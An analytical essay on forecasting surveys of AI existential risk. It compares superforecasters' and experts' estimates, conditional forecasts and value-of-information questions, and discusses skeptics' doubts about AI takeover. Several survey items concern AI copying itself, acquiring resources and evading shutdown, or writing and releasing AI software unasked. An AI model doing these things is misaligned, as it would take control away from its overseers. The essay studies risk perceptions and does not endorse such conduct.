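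The survey after the 2022 tournament asked people to assume that AGI can replace all human labor by 2070 and, separately, that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year by then. Hadshar compares their answers with their tournament forecasts. All figures are median forecasts for human extinction.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
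| By 2100, given AGI | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, given AGI | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, given very fast growth | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, given very fast growth | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI, which suggests that doubt about its arrival had kept the estimate low. But the experts' estimate tripled under the same assumption. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to about six times, which closed only about 18% of the gap on a log scale. In percentage points, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5. Assuming fast growth instead closes about half of the gap on the log scale, but only because the experts gave a lower estimate than when they assumed AGI, while the superforecasters' estimate was 1% in both cases.

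The two groups' forecasts for 2200 are much closer together. Nobody asked them for a 2200 forecast without the AGI assumption, so we can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from that assumption and how much from the extra century.

Even the 18% is uncertain, because only the first row specifies AI as the cause, while the later questions were about human extinction from any cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had already put the chance of such extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert had put it at 6%. Each group's median was the same after assuming AGI. People answering a question about AGI probably had AI in mind, but if they took the wording literally, assuming AGI may have barely changed their estimates.

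A newer survey avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by the institute's long-running panel, LEAP. Experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

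The second scenario weakens both the doubt about arrival and the bottleneck doubt, since its AI can do physical work. The fivefold increase suggests that these two doubts together matter a lot to the experts. But the median expert still gave humanity a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, so the experts must have other reasons for hope.

### What would change a skeptic's mind?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants about 37 possible events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each one, participants said how likely it was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. The researchers then calculated each event's value of information.

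Their example is Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. A move from an old estimate *q* to a new estimate *p* scores:

p × log₁₀(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₁₀((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This gives 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00266 for a no. Weighted by how likely Alice thinks each answer is, the question is worth:

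0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to her. This question is worth about 2% of that, which counted as a good result in the study.

People with low estimates can't consistently expect them to rise much. A skeptic at 0.1% can't see more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Their statements about how they would change their estimates after a surprise are more revealing. The table gives the skeptics' medians for some of the events.

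| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Estimate of catastrophe if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become nearly sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1% | 0.10% |
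| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The question about lethal technology had the second-highest value of information for the skeptics. It asked whether a panel of top superforecasters would be more than 90% sure that such a technology was coming. Five of the seven skeptics who answered said a yes would worry them more, and the median estimate was about four times as high with a yes as with a no. So the difficulty of killing everyone seems to be a crux for several of them. Removing one of the three independent doubts in the example above has a similar effect, raising the AI's chance from 2.7% to 9%.

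The robotics question is a weak test of the bottleneck doubt. The median skeptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all. But a single demonstration with a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari would have been enough for a yes, and that is far from an industry that can run without people. Flint, a skeptic who thought the event 75% likely, would have kept an estimate of 1.1% whether or not it happened. Flint had also agreed that the cost of exterminating humanity was a crux, and building a model car has little bearing on that.

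An appendix to the study lists nine of the eleven skeptics as unmoved by the robotics result, but some of its labels appear to be swapped. The main text says that result would make all the worried participants more worried, which matches the row labeled coding, not the one labeled robotics. In the coding row, six skeptics were unmoved and five became more worried. If six is the right number, the bottleneck doubt mattered to more of the skeptics than the appendix suggests.

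The question about copying and shutdown is whether METR or a similar evaluation group will conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median worried participant 25%.

Nine of the eleven skeptics said that a yes would worry them more. This is evidence against the idea that people with low estimates replace each refuted argument with a new one. James came closest to doing that, listing in advance several reasons why a yes might not matter: the AI might only just have the abilities, it might never use them to hurt anyone, and people would probably strengthen their safeguards in response. Each point is reasonable, but someone with a list like this ready can accept almost any demonstration without changing their estimate.

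This question was also the best one the study found for bringing the two sides closer, though the effect would be small. The researchers illustrate this with Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a worried participant at 22.9%. They expect the answer to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that would come from Yael becoming less worried if the answer is no, since Blake would rise only to 0.22% if it is yes.

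None of the 37 events would raise the skeptics' median estimate above 1.3%, not even two incidents in which AI killed large numbers of people. This could be because the skeptics have several separate reasons for doubt, and if one failed, the others would still hold. A wider skepticism that no single piece of evidence could overturn would explain the result equally well. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together, which they would have needed to do to tell the two explanations apart.

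### Nuclear war and engineered viruses

Someone skeptical of catastrophes in general should give low estimates for nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. This table shows the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reports them. The biological figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because some funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

| Cause | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
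|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters gave mass death about a one in eleven chance this century, and thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause it. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Judging by the ratios in the last column, they thought an AI catastrophe was nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to go on to kill almost everyone. If they had simply assumed that some people always survive, these ratios should have been much closer together.

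The experts gave higher estimates for every source of extinction, including nuclear weapons and disease, but Rosenberg and colleagues note that the difference was much larger for AI. For all causes combined, the experts' median was 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Subtracting AI's share from the totals is crude, since medians don't add up neatly and the experts behind the two figures may not be the same people. It still gives an interesting result:

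- Catastrophe from causes other than AI: about 8% for experts and 7% for superforecasters
- Extinction from causes other than AI: about 3% for experts and 0.6% for superforecasters

The two groups nearly agree on how likely dangers other than AI are to kill a tenth of humanity, but their estimates of the chance that those dangers kill everyone differ by a factor of about five. The superforecasters' wider skepticism therefore seems to be about extinction, and the low probability they give to an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors needs an explanation specific to AI.

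Engineered pathogens complicate this. Hadshar compares the tournament's results with Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%. That is 26 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction from AI. Ord's figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs, but his figure for nuclear war, 0.1%, is only about 1.4 times theirs. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction, but he does so for all three dangers. So the definition alone can't explain why he and the superforecasters are so close on nuclear war and so far apart on AI and engineered pathogens.

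AI and engineered viruses are new technologies whose worst effects nobody has seen, while nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. Low estimators may be reluctant to give much weight to dangers without a track record. This reluctance would be broader than any of the three doubts, but narrower than a general belief that disasters don't happen.

The superforecasters also weren't dismissive of AI risk, despite their low estimates. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, they gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear weapons first only when they had $50 billion to divide and had to assume that nobody else was spending anything.

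### When AI progress beat the forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The biggest surprise was that AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

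If a general expectation of slow change caused these misses, the superforecasters should also have predicted less progress than the experts in other fields, and in green technology they did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tons that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.6 million. Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, so the superforecasters' lower forecasts were more accurate than the experts' there, though they were less accurate on AI.

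The results give some support to the habit of expecting little change. On the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Such a rule works well until something speeds up, as AI did.

Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with beliefs about existential risk. That accuracy is a weak test of who is right about takeover, since predicting the price of hydrogen well is little evidence of knowing whether a hostile AI could win. But superforecasters who were badly surprised by AI progress now have a reason to trust their sense of its pace less. If the pace they expected was one of their main reasons for a low estimate, they should have raised the estimate.

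Superforecasters' expectations for AI have risen. When LEAP began, they most often chose "technology of the decade" to describe AI's likely impact. By the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, their most common choice was "technology of the century", chosen by 43%. The share of experts choosing that answer rose from 38% to 53%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems.

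The superforecasters are now slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP for the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A forecaster can expect an event of that size and still give a very low estimate of takeover.

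The same is true of MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organizations carry on as they are. A catastrophe in that paper could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 survey doesn't give the superforecasters' medians for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, so it doesn't show whether their estimates of catastrophe rose along with their expectations for AI. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts and superforecasters forecast similar progress on most questions, but their written rationales showed deep disagreements about the reasons. They may therefore agree about the next few years but have very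 different ideas about what comes after.

A low estimate that hasn't moved since 2023 wouldn't prove that the person who holds it is stubborn either. The skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said in advance that some kinds of progress wouldn't change their estimates much. They gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and their median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. Barely changing an estimate after AI solved such problems would be consistent with that forecast.

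### Two ideas of the default

Several participants in that study thought the disagreement was about more than AI. Teshi, a worried participant, contrasted two ways of estimating the risk, as Soares did in criticizing Carlsmith's argument. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction ("default-success"), while the worried group multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for survival ("default-failure"). With four steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%. The choice of default can therefore affect a person's estimate more than their beliefs about robots or rival AIs do.

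The skeptics also distrusted long arguments. Three of them said their main disagreement with the other side was about the number of steps needed for extinction. Gus had discussed enough thought experiments at college to treat them with "a high degree of skepticism". Blake thought that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The worried participants agreed that such arguments often fail, but thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as superhuman AI.

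This distrust of theory ought to weaken some of the skeptics' own arguments too. Nobody has seen rival AIs stop a takeover, and the claim that they would is as theoretical as the claim that they wouldn't. Someone who trusted neither claim would have no obvious reason to settle on 0.1%, unless they already assumed that humanity will be fine until someone shows otherwise.

The call between Blake and Wesley illustrates that assumption. Wesley compared humanity to someone driving along a highway with the accelerator stuck. The driver can still steer, but the car keeps speeding up, and Wesley expected a crash without being able to say exactly how it would happen. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1. Blake suspected that people focus on this century because they live in it.

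Wesley then asked whether existing safeguards would be enough to control powerful AI. Blake said they didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Blake admitted that this might seem inconsistent with such a low forecast. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to millions of possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake said this was "maybe" a fair description. Wesley asked why nearly all of those unknown possibilities should be good for humans.

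This exchange is the study's clearest sign of an outlook that persists when particular arguments fail. Blake conceded an important point about safety without changing the estimate, and later compared the search for something that would change it to pinning jello to a wall. But this is one conversation with one skeptic, and Blake's position was more coherent than Wesley thought. Complexity does make any specific disaster in a specific period less likely, although it doesn't show whether the other outcomes are safe.

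Blake's other forecasts suggest that the time frame was a large part of the reason for the low estimate. Blake told Pascal that on another platform they had put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4%, about twenty times their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The rest of the group showed a similar pattern when the researchers asked about bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

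| Period | Skeptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

Over a thousand years the two groups almost agree. (The rows don't add up because they are medians.) If the skeptics had relied mainly on the limits doubt, their estimates should have stayed low, since a ceiling on what intelligence can achieve would still exist in 2500. People and machines can eventually overcome bottlenecks, though, by building enough factories and robots. The pattern fits a belief that change comes slowly better than a belief that AI can never become dangerous. But the list mixes extinction with outcomes that leave most people alive, so we can't use it to tell how the skeptics' estimates of takeover changed over time.

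At least one skeptic, Ike, raised all three doubts in a single reply to Pascal. Ike asked whether an AI might be stopped by "lack of ingenuity and resources", by humans with AIs nearly as good as the attacker, or by not having developed fast enough. Ike treated these as separate obstacles that should each lower the overall risk. But if they all follow from an expectation of slow change, Ike was counting one reason three times.

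The skeptics also trusted particular people. The most informative question for them was whether, by 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more. If so, the median skeptic's own estimate would move to 1%, and if not, to 0.02%. For the worried group, the most informative question with a deadline of 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. That question was uninformative to the median skeptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treated such changes of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence. But each group expected to find that evidence convincing mainly if it had convinced people like themselves.

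### Do high estimators pass the same tests?

High estimators, like low estimators, may be choosing arguments to fit an outlook. The experts in the 2022 tournament were more worried than the superforecasters about every source of extinction, which could reflect general alarm as easily as knowledge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk were extreme only in their long-run forecasts, as we would expect if their estimates came partly from a worldview that short-run questions don't test.

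Hadshar reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, who numbered only five, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters' advantage over the experts on this measure came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. So we can't conclude that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting whether AI will cause extinction.

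The worried participants in the 2023 study were also unreliable judges of their own cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them twice how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17%, lower than their usual estimate, when they spent about an hour on it. One of them gave 90% and another 6%.

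They also disagreed about whether other events would be good or bad news. Three of the eleven would be less worried if METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. Six thought that economic growth above 15% a year would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought the opposite. If almost any event can support a high estimate, the estimate probably rests on something else.

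The worried participants often didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates by much, yet several of them lowered their estimates substantially during the study because governments were paying more attention to AI. This is a rare check on what people say would change their minds. The worried participants' statements proved partly wrong within two months, and the skeptics' could be equally unreliable.

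In one respect, the high estimates look less like the product of a fixed outlook. If most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed that they had a theoretical solution, the worried group's median would fall from 25% to 2%. If the named alignment researchers halved their estimates, it would fall to 6%. No event in the study moved the skeptics by a comparable number of percentage points. But the worried group would choose the experts who judged the solution, so this may partly be another case of trusting their own side.

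### The missing ratings

Nobody seems to have asked the same people to rate all three doubts, which would be the simplest test of whether they are separate. Field's survey found that relaxed beliefs about AI tend to go together, but it didn't cover physical bottlenecks or rival AIs. The reviews of Carlsmith's argument show that low estimators doubt different premises, which suggests separate reasons, but all three doubts can fall under the single premise about disempowerment. The study by Rosenberg and colleagues recorded which arguments people mentioned, but someone who never mentions rival AIs may still be counting on them.

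A better survey would tell people to assume that a hostile superhuman AI exists, then ask how likely it is to overpower humanity and how likely each doubt is to be right. It would then ask for the first estimate again with each doubt assumed false, first one at a time and then in combination. If the doubts are independent, the combined effect of assuming two false should be roughly the product of their separate effects. If people keep finding new reasons for the same number, assuming all three false should barely change their estimate, and the survey could ask what they were relying on instead.

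The same people would also need to answer similar questions about engineered viruses, and to retake the whole survey after a few years of AI progress. Retaking it would show whether their estimates change as they had predicted, which conditional forecasts alone can't show. The survey would need many more people than the 2023 study. With eleven skeptics, researchers could confidently distinguish a correlation between two of the doubts from chance only if it were about 0.6 or higher, while with a hundred, 0.2 would be enough.
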